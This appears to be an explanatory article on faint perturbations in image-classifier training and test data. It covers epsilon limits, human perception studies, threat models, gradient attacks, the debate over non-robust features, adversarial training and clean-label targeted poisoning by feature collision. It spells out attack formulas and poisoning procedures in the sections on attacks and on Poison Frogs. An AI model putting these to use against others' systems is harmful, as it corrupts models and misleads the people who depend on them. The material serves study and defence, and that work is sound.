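# Imperceptible Perturbations in Training Data: Adversarial Examples, Data Poisoning and Accidental Artifacts

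## What an imperceptible perturbation is, and what an attacker is assumed to control

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as cat or dog, or healthy or cancerous tissue. Changes too faint for most people to notice can make the classifier give a wrong answer. An attacker can add such a change to a picture given to a trained classifier, which makes the picture an adversarial example. An attacker can also alter the pictures the classifier learns from, which is called data poisoning. Cameras, scanners and compression software also leave faint, regular marks in pictures without anyone intending it.

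Security researchers study the deliberate changes, while people who build scientific datasets mostly deal with the accidental ones. Contamination is any unwanted signal in training data, planted or accidental. An artifact is a signal that comes from how someone collected or processed the data rather than from the thing in the picture.

### How a classifier learns from labelled pictures

To a computer, a picture is a grid of whole numbers. For example, each pixel in an 800 by 600 color photograph has three brightness values, for red, green and blue, each between 0 and 255 (Krishna, 2026). That makes 1.44 million numbers. Much of the research on attacks uses far smaller pictures. CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes, contains pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers each. It has 50,000 pictures for training and 10,000 for testing (Stanford CS231n, 2025). Each picture comes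 with a label, the name of its class.

The simplest classifier in that course multiplies the 3,072 numbers by a table of weights and adds a constant for each class: f(x, W) = Wx + b. This gives ten scores, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. A neural network chains many such layers, with a simple non-linear step between them. Its last layers represent the picture as a heavily processed list of numbers, and researchers call the space of such lists feature space.

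Training is the search for good weights. The program computes scores for a batch of training pictures, then uses them to compute the loss, a number that is large when the scores don't match the labels and close to zero when they do. It then uses calculus to find the gradient, which gives, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and by how much. The program moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss and takes the next batch. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, trained CIFAR-10 networks in batches of 64 pictures for 100 passes through nine tenths of the training data, or about 70,000 steps. Their ordinary networks then classified about 92 to 94 percent of the test pictures correctly. The test pictures are held-out data, which means they were not used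 to set the weights.

This procedure can use any pattern in the numbers that lowers the loss, whether the pattern comes from the animal or from the camera, because nothing in the procedure refers to cats or ships.

### The epsilon limit

Attack research needs a rule for how far a picture may change. The usual rule, as Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, describe it, is that no pixel may move from its original value by more than a set amount, in any of the three colours. That amount is the amplitude of the perturbation, written ε (epsilon). If x is the original picture and x + δ the altered one, the rule is

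max |δᵢ| ≤ ε, also written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where i runs over all the numbers in the picture. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use the customary value for CIFAR-10, 8/255. This means at most 8 steps on the 255-step brightness scale, or about 3 percent of the full range. A red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. All 3,072 values may move by the full 8 steps at once and the picture still obeys the limit.

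The original argument for this rule was mainly about the precision of digital devices, not human eyesight. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) traces it to 2014 work by Goodfellow and colleagues, who reasoned that these devices round brightness to whole steps and so cannot register changes below a certain size. The 2016 paper calls the choice reasonable but arbitrary. In an ordinary 8-bit picture, rounding hides changes of less than one step, but not changes of eight steps.

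Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, tested whether any limit of this type matches what people see. Participants gradually strengthened a change to a photograph and stopped when it first looked different from the original. The analysis included the 42 of 68 participants who passed attention checks. On a photograph of a cat, the median participant noticed a change to an 8-by-12-pixel rectangle at 35 brightness steps and a change to a 101-by-101-pixel rectangle at only 12, so no single epsilon can mark the threshold of visibility for both.

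A further comparison counts against all pixel p-norms, which combine the sizes of the individual changes but ignore where in the picture they fall. The researchers altered 288 red values in the cat photograph. The median participant noticed the changes at 62 steps when they were scattered at random, but at 37 when they were around the cat's eyes. Any p-norm assigns the same size to both changes at the same number of steps. The participants could return to the original at any time, which somebody inspecting a real dataset usually cannot do, so an inspector would probably notice only larger changes.

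The limit errs in both directions. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, points out that it excludes some invisible changes, such as moving the whole picture up by one pixel, and admits some visible ones, such as noise on a smooth, even surface. Studies of 8/255 itself disagree widely:

- Redgrave and Czajka showed bird photographs to 330 people, who spotted more than 80 percent of the pictures altered at 8/255 and missed nearly all of those altered at 1/255.
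- In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), volunteers who compared original and altered face photographs picked the wrong one 39 percent of the time at 8/255. At 16/255 they erred 12 percent of the time, and at 4/255 they did no better than guessing.
- In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), participants flagged just 27.4 percent of the pictures altered at 8/255, although they knew that they were looking for alterations.

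These studies used different pictures and instructions, and their attacks also produced different patterns. The pattern makes a large difference to how noticeable a perturbation is. The 2026 study also compared four attack methods at the same limit, 16/255. Participants picked out 84 percent of the pictures from the most conspicuous method, but only about 30 percent from each of the two least conspicuous. *RAID* (2025), a collection of altered pictures for testing detectors of AI-generated images, does not use the word "imperceptible", even for its 8/255 set.

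Sometimes a change within the limit alters what the picture shows. Bartoldson and colleagues attacked their best network with 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, and it misclassified 2,629, including some it had already got wrong before the attack. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 then classified those 2,629 pictures, and judging by their answers, 727 no longer matched their labels. This evidence is limited because the only human judges were three team members and pictures of 32 by 32 pixels are easy to degrade. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes a similar case, in which both the model and human observers mistook a house for a road after an 8/255 change. Both results concern networks built to resist attack, and earlier work suggests that pictures made to fool such networks are more likely to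 fool people than pictures made to fool other networks.

Even a very faint change can affect people's judgments. Veerabadran and colleagues showed participants two altered versions of one photograph and asked which looked more like, say, a cat. With changes of only 2 brightness steps, people chose the version that the attack had pushed towards "cat" 52 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. A neural network that had not been used to make the pictures chose that version 85.3 percent of the time. It is usually safest to read "imperceptible" in an attack paper as "within epsilon" unless the paper reports a test on people.

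### Three meanings of "small"

Epsilon measures only the amplitude of a perturbation. Researchers also call contamination small when it affects few training examples. The poisoned share is the fraction of training examples that are contaminated; in CIFAR-10, a share of 1 percent is 500 pictures. Epsilon and the poisoned share are independent. An attacker may completely repaint 500 pictures and leave the other 49,500 unchanged, or change all 50,000 by no more than 8/255.

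Contamination can also be small in the sense that it is only weakly correlated with the label. Redgrave and Czajka, following earlier work, formalize this for two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any number f(x) computed from a picture, shifted so that its average is zero, and it is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero. Suppose that half the pictures are cats (y = +1) and half are dogs (y = −1), and that a mark appears on 55 percent of the cat pictures and 45 percent of the dog pictures. Let f be +1 where the mark is present and −1 where it is absent. The average of y · f(x) is then 0.1, and a classifier based only on the mark is right 55 percent of the time. If the mark appears on every cat picture and no dog picture, the average is 1 and the classifier is always right.

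A mark of that last kind may change brightness by a single step, so nobody would see it, yet it would predict the label perfectly. A large date stamp that appears equally often in both classes would be obvious to everyone but useless for telling cats from dogs.

A weak correlation with the label does not guarantee that a shortcut is safe either. A shortcut is a signal that predicts the label in the training data but not in the world. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that networks learn a shortcut more readily the more strongly it correlates with the label. But *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) shows that how easily a network can extract a feature may matter more than how well the feature predicts the label. A network can therefore rely on a modestly correlated feature that is easy to extract instead of a more predictive one that is harder to compute.

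### Threat models

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can change. The standard reference is *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues updated in March 2025.

The taxonomy groups attacks mainly by whether the attacker wants to make a system useless in general (availability), cause particular wrong answers (integrity), or obtain leaked information (privacy). Poisoning for availability lowers the model's overall accuracy. Integrity attacks include evasion, in which the attacker alters an input to a finished model, and two forms of poisoning. Targeted poisoning causes errors on one or a few chosen inputs, while backdoor poisoning causes errors on any input that contains a set pattern, called the trigger.

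An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows the training data and every detail of the model, to black-box, where the attacker can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. Gray-box covers everything in between. White-box attackers are rare in practice, but Vassilev and colleagues justify assuming one as a way to test the worst case. The success rate in a white-box experiment is therefore an upper estimate of the danger from an attacker who knows less.

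The attacker's power can be control over the training data, the test inputs, the model or its source code, or permission to query the model. Backdoors need control of both training data and test inputs, because the attacker has to plant the trigger during training and present it later. The taxonomy also records whether the attacker chooses the labels. In a clean-label attack, the attacker does not. For example, a malware author can submit a file to a shared collection, but antivirus software labels it. For images, this means in practice that the labels look correct to a person who checks them. *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhu, Yu and Gao, 2025) combines this condition with the epsilon limit. Each training image x becomes x + δ(x), no value changes by more than ε, and the label stays the same.

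The NIST taxonomy dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, before poisoning was used against deep networks. It targeted software that generated signatures for computer worms. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) attacked a classifier that separates two classes by a boundary. They started with a mislabelled picture of a handwritten digit and repeatedly adjusted it in the direction that most increased the retrained classifier's errors. Adding one such picture to 100 training pictures raised the error rate from 2–5 percent to 15–20 percent. Their attacker knew the algorithm and all the training data, chose a false label and had no epsilon limit, so the attack was small only in the share of training data it poisoned.

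| Situation | Usual name | What is typically small | Accuracy on held-out pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker changes the test input | Evasion, by an adversarial example | Amplitude | Unaffected on unaltered pictures |
| An attacker changes a few training examples | Targeted attack or backdoor; sometimes an availability attack | Poisoned share, often amplitude too | Nearly normal, unless the aim is to ruin accuracy |
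| An attacker changes the whole training set | Availability attack | Amplitude only | Low on clean pictures |
| There is no attacker | Artifact, possibly a shortcut | Nothing need be | High if the held-out pictures carry the same artifact |

Control over a whole training set is a realistic assumption when the "attacker" is the data's owner. Zhu and colleagues describe a company that publishes part of its driving footage but first perturbs every picture, so that nobody can train a good model on the published footage without permission.

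The NIST taxonomy expressly excludes flaws that cause failures without adversarial use, which makes sense for a security document. Accidental artifacts therefore fall outside it. An artifact has no attacker whose goal, knowledge and power can be described. Nobody limited its amplitude or the number of examples it affects, and nobody tuned it to do damage.

### Why a random split cannot reveal a shared artifact

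Most researchers obtain their held-out data by randomly splitting one collection into a training part and a test part. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows with a toy example that such a test can fail to reveal what a network has learned. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned the positions.

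At least three features distinguish the classes in the original pictures: the object's shape, its position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three also work on any test set with the same arrangement, so we can't tell from a high score which one the network uses. That depends partly on the network's design, since a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in a picture, could not have used position.

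The same arithmetic applies to a faint artifact. In a set of 10,000 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs, one camera might have taken 90 percent of the cats and 10 percent of the dogs, and a second camera the rest. A model that recognises only the camera would then be right 90 percent of the time. If a researcher sets aside 2,000 of the photographs at random for testing, the two cameras appear among them in nearly the same proportions, and the model again scores about 90 percent. A larger test set would only measure that figure more precisely. The model would score 50 percent on photographs where each camera took as many cats as dogs.

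Testing on a random split of the data reveals overfitting, where a model has learned peculiarities of individual training pictures that do not recur in the test set. It cannot reveal that a model relies on a pattern present in both sets, whether accidental or planted. If an attacker has added a trigger and a false label to some of the pictures before the split, the test set contains such pictures too, and the attacker's label is scored as correct. To expose reliance on such a pattern, the test pictures have to differ from the training pictures in the suspected feature, for instance by coming from a camera that took none of the training pictures.

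## Adversarial examples: small changes that mislead a trained classifier

Adversarial examples do not alter the training data. They are still relevant to contaminated training data because a new model can learn from the same faint changes, as a 2019 experiment showed.

### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, started from a picture x that a network classified correctly and chose a wrong class l. They then searched for the smallest change r that would make the network answer l:

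minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l.

Here f is the classifier and ‖r‖₂ is the L2 size of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. An exact solution is impractical for a neural network, so they used a standard optimisation program that balanced the size of the change against the loss for class l. They altered photographs until AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled every one an ostrich. The average change across 64 photographs was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two brightness steps out of 255.

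Perturbations built for one network often misled another. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, perturbations built for a network with two layers of 200 units made a network with two layers of 100 units misread 20.3 percent of the digits. Random noise of a larger average size caused no errors in the second network. Many of the perturbations also misled networks trained on a separate half of the data, so overfitting to particular training pictures could not be the whole cause.

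A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published what became the field's best-known image in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They changed each value in a photograph by about one brightness step, and the network GoogLeNet classified it differently. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reports that the answer changed from "panda" to "gibbon".

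### Why many small changes add up

Their explanation begins with a linear classifier, which multiplies each of the n numbers in a picture by a weight and adds up the results. If w is the list of weights and η the perturbation, the new score is

w · (x + η) = w · x + w · η.

To make w · η as large as possible without changing any value by more than ε, the attacker raises each value with a positive weight by ε and lowers each value with a negative weight by ε, so η = ε sign(w). Every term then increases the score, and the total increase is εmn, where m is the average size of a weight.

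A CIFAR-10 picture has n = 3,072 values between 0 and 1. If the weights are all +1 or −1 and ε = 8/255, or about 0.0314, the aligned perturbation shifts the score by 0.0314 × 3,072, or about 96. If the attacker instead moves each value up or down by 8/255 at random, about half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. The typical shift is then ε√n, or 0.0314 × 55.4, which is about 1.7. This is about 55 times smaller than the aligned shift, although both perturbations have the same amplitude.

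Whether a shift of 96 is large depends on how much the score varies from picture to picture. If pixel values varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, scores would have a standard deviation of about 14, so a shift of 96 would be much larger than the ordinary differences between pictures. This is only a rough guide, because real pixels are correlated with their neighbours. The gap between the effects of adversarial changes and random changes of the same size also widens with resolution. For a 224 by 224 colour photograph, which has 150,528 values, the same calculation gives a shift of about 4,700 for the adversarial change and 12 for the random one.

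Goodfellow and colleagues tested the argument on a linear classifier that separated handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6 percent to 99 percent at ε = 0.25. This is a change of about 64 brightness steps, but the digits are nearly pure black and white, so people can still read them.

Deep networks are not linear, but their designers build them from parts that behave almost linearly over small distances because this makes them easier to train. The linear argument therefore explains well why attacks can work with little computation. It explains less well which directions a network is sensitive to. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) also object, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust.

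### One-step attacks and projected gradient descent

An attacker who knows the network can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture instead of the weights, to see which way to move each pixel value. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes one step of full size in the harmful direction:

x′ = x + ε sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)),

where L is the loss, θ the network's weights and y the correct label. To push the picture towards a chosen class t, the attacker lowers the loss for that class:

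x′ = x − ε sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, t)).

At ε = 0.25, the first formula made a neural network misclassify 89.4 percent of MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent in its wrong answers.

The gradient describes the loss only close to the current picture, so a single large step may overshoot. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) writes it as

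xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₖ, y))),

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, returns any value that has left the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. With a limit of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, a red value of 120 can reach 128 in four steps. If the fifth step would take it to 130, the projection puts it back to 128. The value can also turn round and go down if the gradient changes sign.

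### The relabelling experiment

By 2019 many researchers regarded adversarial examples as flaws in the models, caused by overfitting or by the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions. Ilyas and colleagues argued instead that networks are sensitive to faint patterns because those patterns help classify ordinary pictures.

Their argument extends the definition of a useful feature given earlier, one for which the average of y · f(x) is above zero. Such a feature is robustly useful if the average stays above zero after an attacker has done the worst permitted damage to every picture:

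average of [ min over permitted δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. An attacker with a limit of 8/255 can erase the one-step mark described earlier from the cats and add it to the dogs, so that the mark predicts the wrong label every time. A cat's overall shape survives such an attack. Ordinary training rewards both features equally for their usefulness.

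To test whether real collections contain useful non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which, by design, only such features pointed to the right answer:

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 with correct labels.
2. For each training picture they chose a target class t. In one version they drew t at random. In the other they always took the next class in the list, so that every cat became a "deer".
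3. They perturbed the picture with 100 steps of projected gradient descent to make the network classify it as t. The L2 size of the perturbation could be at most 0.5, which averages out at about 2.3 brightness steps per value.
4. They gave the altered picture the label t. To a person it looked like the original picture with a wrong label.
5. They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures and tested it on normal, correctly labelled ones.

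They repeated the experiment with larger photographs from ImageNet, grouped into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect, and allowed perturbations with an L2 size of up to 3.

| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 test pictures | Accuracy on normal ImageNet test pictures, nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class, with that label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
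| Perturbed towards the next class, with that label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would be right 10 percent of the time on CIFAR-10. In the training set for the last row, every picture labelled "deer" visibly showed a cat, so a network that learned only what people see would label cats in the test set as deer and get almost everything wrong. The network was right 43.7 percent of the time, so it must have learned from the perturbations, and what it learned must also occur in unaltered pictures.

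Ilyas and colleagues also tried the reverse. They built pictures that kept mainly the features used by a network trained to resist attacks, and trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. The new network classified 85.4 percent of normal test pictures correctly, and 21.9 percent of pictures attacked at an L2 size of 0.5. An ordinary network scored 0 percent under that attack, so changing the data alone had produced some robustness. The network trained to resist attacks still did much better, at 70.9 percent. The gap was wider when Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the test at 8/255 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. The network trained on the altered pictures scored 2.0 percent, and the one trained to resist attacks scored 61.6 percent.

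### The dispute over the experiment

The online journal *Distill* published several replies in August 2019. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, questioned the random-label version. If a robust feature has the value +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, it does not predict the random labels at first. But if an attacker can move it by 0.1, the attack raises it by 0.1 in every picture labelled "cat" and lowers it by 0.1 in every picture labelled "dog", so a new network can learn it. Goh trained a linear classifier on robust features alone and reached 23.5 percent on the normal CIFAR-10 test set. The total of 88 percent that Goh compares this with is for ImageNet; the CIFAR-10 total is 63.3 percent, which makes the leak look more serious. In the next-class version the same method gave only 6.8 percent, less than guessing would, so Goh found no leak there.

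*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the pictures are not perturbed. Wallace trained a network briefly, used it to label the CIFAR-10 training pictures, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on these pictures and their wrong labels still classified 49.7 percent of the test pictures correctly. The first network's errors contain information about what it has learned. For example, if it associates green backgrounds with frogs, it will label a horse on grass as a frog, and the new network will learn the same association. Wallace therefore interpreted the 2019 result as a form of distillation, the transfer of one model's knowledge to another through its outputs. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, who had reported that result, accepted that features pass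 from one network to the other, but replied that this could produce an accurate network only if the features were useful on normal pictures.

The most direct challenge came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, who built adversarial examples meant to contain no useful feature. The attack minimised

L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y),

where f is the network under attack and the fᵢ are ten others trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The first term pushes f towards the wrong class t. The second keeps the other networks' answers correct, which should rule out any pattern that all the networks have learned.

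At 8/255, these examples misled the original network 98.6 percent of the time but a newly trained one only 0.8 percent. Examples made with ordinary projected gradient descent misled them 99.6 and 52.1 percent of the time, respectively. Nakkiran then repeated the next-class experiment. A new network trained on pictures with ordinary perturbations classified 23.7 percent of normal test pictures correctly. When the training pictures had featureless perturbations instead, the network was right on 2.5 percent and gave the shifted label, such as "deer" for a cat, 75.9 percent of the time, because it had learned the visible content.

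Nakkiran also constructed a case where overfitting alone makes a classifier vulnerable to small changes. The task was to tell nearly black squares from nearly white ones, with a tenth of the labels wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple classifier could withstand changes of 0.9. A network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels failed on almost every test picture after a change of 0.01, but stopping the training early produced a robust network.

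Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They added that Nakkiran's examples did not transfer to other networks or teach anything useful to a network trained on them, which fits their view that attacks transfer because different networks learn the same features. There is therefore little disagreement that both kinds exist, but it is less clear how useful non-robust features are outside this kind of task. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they should be called useful, and *On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023) cites evidence that they do poorly when a network learns without labels or when researchers reuse it for another task.

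Nakkiran noted that if the altered pictures keep their correct labels, a new network trained on them learns wrong answers. "Training sets altered so that models learn nothing useful" covers this attack.

### Newer explanations

According to Crawford and colleagues, the proportion of each kind of adversarial example depends on the amplitude. They attacked a CIFAR-10 network and measured how much each successful perturbation changed the average output of four other networks trained in the same way. At 1/255, 64 percent of the successful attacks barely affected the other four, so they exploited a quirk of one network. That share fell to 15 percent at 5/255 and 0.2 percent at 8/255, the customary limit. At that limit, standard attacks on an ordinary network therefore mostly alter patterns that separately trained networks share. Flips, small rotations and similar changes restored the correct answer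 for 86 percent of examples built to mislead only one network, compared with 4.5 percent of ordinary adversarial examples.

Another proposed cause of adversarial examples is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features then overlap, so activating one slightly activates others. An ordinary picture activates few features at once, which keeps the interference small, but an attacker can weakly activate many features that all interfere with the same target. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, studied small networks that had to represent 100 features in 20 dimensions. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, and training against attacks reduced both. They suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples, but in a real image classifier they could measure superposition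 only indirectly and could not vary it.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, make the more limited claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. In small networks without superposition, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. In image classifiers, they compared the overlap between classes in the last layer with an attack's side effects on classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the network had to compress its ten classes into two dimensions, but only 0.16 with ten dimensions. Overlap in the last layer therefore explains much less when a network has room for all its classes.

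Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, links this work to the 2019 theory. In artificial data with 30 strong features and 70 faint ones, a network trained against attacks dropped exactly the 70 faint ones. This is unsurprising because the permitted attack was several times larger than the faint features.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation. In an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the region of images confidently assigned to one class spreads over about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible independent directions, while real photographs of one class spread over only about 10. If a class region fills nearly the whole space, every image lies close to every class. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had smaller regions, though even the best still spread over about 250 directions.

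This is a correlation, and the method may exaggerate it. The researchers started from random noise and changed it until the network classified it with high confidence. A tiny change is enough for a fragile network, so the samples remain almost pure noise, which spreads over nearly all directions anyway. The count therefore partly measures the fragility it is supposed to explain.

### Are people swayed too?

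In the study by Veerabadran and colleagues described earlier, adversarial perturbations moved people's choices only slightly away from chance, and far less than they moved a network's. People may therefore be slightly sensitive to some of the same patterns, but the result doesn't suggest that they would mistake a panda for a gibbon.

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes a study in which participants chose the label they thought a machine would give each adversarial image, and did better than chance on most of the images. This is weaker evidence about perception, because people can work out what might confuse a machine without being confused themselves.

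### Adversarial training and its cost

The main defence is to train on attacked pictures. For each batch, the program first searches for damaging perturbations and then adjusts the weights to classify the altered pictures correctly:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a classifier on a mixture of clean and attacked digits, which cut the error rate under their one-step attack from 89.4 to 17.9 percent and the error rate on clean digits from 0.94 to 0.84 percent. Training with random noise of the same amplitude left the error rate under attack at 86 to 90 percent, as the linear argument would suggest.

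On photographs, the defence usually lowers accuracy on clean pictures. It fell from 95.3 to 90.8 percent for Ilyas and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, and from 94.1 to 87.8 percent for Crawford and colleagues' network. The latter's accuracy under attack at 8/255 rose from 0.7 to 61.6 percent. At 16/255 it was only 14.2 percent, so the protection fades quickly beyond the limit used in training.

According to the theory of non-robust features, this drawback arises because the network has to give up patterns that help on clean pictures. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) reports the same shift on three image collections, where ordinary networks learned mainly non-robust features and adversarial training suppressed them. Adversarial training also takes more computing time. Ilyas and colleagues used seven attack steps per batch, so each weight update needed about eight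 gradient computations instead of one.

Researchers compare defences on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests networks with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. A network's robust accuracy is the share of test pictures it classifies correctly under these attacks. This is an upper estimate, because a stronger attack might find perturbations that these four miss. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 networks on the list for CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. *Auto-ART* (2026) selected ten networks from this list, with robust accuracies from 43.2 to 70.7 percent, and Salvatore and colleagues include one with 71.1 percent.

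The 2024 network of Bartoldson and colleagues did better still, with a robust accuracy of 73.7 percent. Its error rate was about 19 percent, not counting errors on pictures that their judges thought no longer matched their labels. That is much lower than the rate for an ordinary network, which gets almost every attacked picture wrong, but still high for pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes.

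Vision-language models learn from pictures paired with text, usually on a far larger scale, but this does not seem to make them immune to adversarial examples. CLIP, a widely used one, is also vulnerable. Salvatore and colleagues measured the geometry of its responses rather than its accuracy under attack. The images that CLIP matched strongly to a phrase such as "a photo of a bedroom" spread over more than 135,000 of 150,528 possible directions and looked like noise to people. Replacing the phrase with a string of random letters gave about the same result.

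## One altered photograph that makes a classifier misread a chosen image

An adversarial example only works if the attacker can alter the picture that the trained network receives. That may be impossible, for instance when a guard supervises a face-recognition camera. A targeted poisoning attack alters the training data and leaves that picture unchanged. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues showed in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) that adding one correctly labeled training picture can be enough to make the network misclassify a chosen picture.

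### Feature collision

The attack involves three pictures. The target t is the picture the attacker wants the network to misread, say a particular fish. The base b is an ordinary picture from the class the attacker wants the network to assign to the target, say a dog. The poison p is a slightly altered copy of the base that still shows a dog, so anyone who labels it will write "dog".

To make the poison, the attacker searches for the picture x that minimises

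‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²,

where f(x) is the list of numbers by which the network represents x just before its final layer. The term ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² is small when the network represents x almost exactly as it represents the fish. The term ‖x − b‖² is small when x looks like the original dog, and β sets how much that matters. The search alternates between a gradient step that brings the features closer to the fish's and a step that replaces the picture with a weighted average of itself and the base.

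The result is an adversarial example, since the original network would take this dog for a fish. Training on it with the label "dog" corrects that mistake, as adversarial training does, but the correction also affects the target. Suppose the victim retrains only the final layer, which gives each picture a score s(x) = w · f(x) + c, positive for dogs and negative for fish. The decision boundary is the flat surface in feature space where the score is zero. The poison starts among the fish, on the wrong side, and therefore adds a large loss. Training turns the boundary until the poison's score is positive. The target's score can differ from the poison's by at most

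|s(t) − s(p)| = |w · (f(t) − f(p))| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖f(t) − f(p)‖.

Dividing a score by ‖w‖ gives the distance to the boundary. If the poison ends up 5 units inside the dog region and the target lies 3 units from the poison, the target must be at least 2 units inside the dog region. The target cannot move the boundary back, because it is not in the training set.

### The dog and fish experiment

Shafahi and colleagues used InceptionV3, a network already trained on ImageNet photographs. They froze every layer except the last, which they retrained on 900 photographs of dogs and 900 of fish. They ran the attack 1,099 times, once for each picture in the test set, adding one poisoned photograph to the training data each time.

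All 1,099 attacks succeeded, with a median confidence of 99.6 percent in the wrong answer. Accuracy on the test set was 99.5 percent before the attack and fell by 0.2 percentage points on average and 0.4 at worst. The success rate was still 100 percent when no value in the poison could change by more than 2 brightness steps.

A year earlier, Koh and Liang (2017) had attacked the same network on the same task in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. They estimated how a small change to one training picture would alter the loss on the target, and adjusted the picture accordingly. Altering one of the 1,800 training pictures changed the network's answer for 335 of 591 targets, or 57 percent. Altering two raised this to 77 percent, and altering ten changed the answer for all but one target. The changes were so small that saving the picture with whole-number brightness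 values would erase them, so the attack works only if the victim trains on unrounded values.

The task was unusually easy to attack. The final layer had 2,048 trainable weights and only 1,801 examples to fit, counting the poison. With more weights than examples, and no duplicate pictures, training can find a boundary that classifies every example correctly, even one with unusual features. The poison's features also stayed close to the target's throughout training because the earlier layers were frozen.

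The poison turned the boundary by 23 degrees on average, mostly during the first pass through the data. Koh and Liang observed that their attack moved the training picture in a direction in which the other pictures vary little. A boundary can turn a long way in such a direction without crossing many ordinary pictures of dogs or fish, which may explain why such a large turn reduced accuracy so little.

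### When every layer can change

Shafahi and colleagues also attacked a small CIFAR-10 network, pretrained on clean data, in which training could adjust all the layers. They wanted the network to classify an airplane as a frog, but one poison was no longer enough. The poison was a frog image that exploited flaws in the early layers to resemble an airplane in feature space. Training on it with the label "frog" changed those layers, so its features moved back toward those of other frogs while the target's features stayed near those of other airplanes.

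To keep the poison and target together, the researchers blended a faint copy of the target into each base:

new base = 0.3 t + 0.7 b.

The attack used about 50 poisons, each made from a different base image. To resist them, the network would have had to learn features that separate the target from all 50. It often failed, and the target moved into the base class along with the poisons. The decision boundary rotated by only a fraction of a degree.

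With 50 poisons, the attack made the network classify a bird as a dog about 60 percent of the time. For airplanes and frogs the rate was 53 percent, and it rose to 70 percent when the researchers chose the airplanes that the network classified correctly but with the least confidence. These poisons were also much less subtle. Where the base image has a pixel value of 100 and the target has 200, the blended poison has 130, a change of 30 brightness steps. A person might still label the picture correctly, but the change is far above the customary limit of 8/255.

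### Surrounding the target

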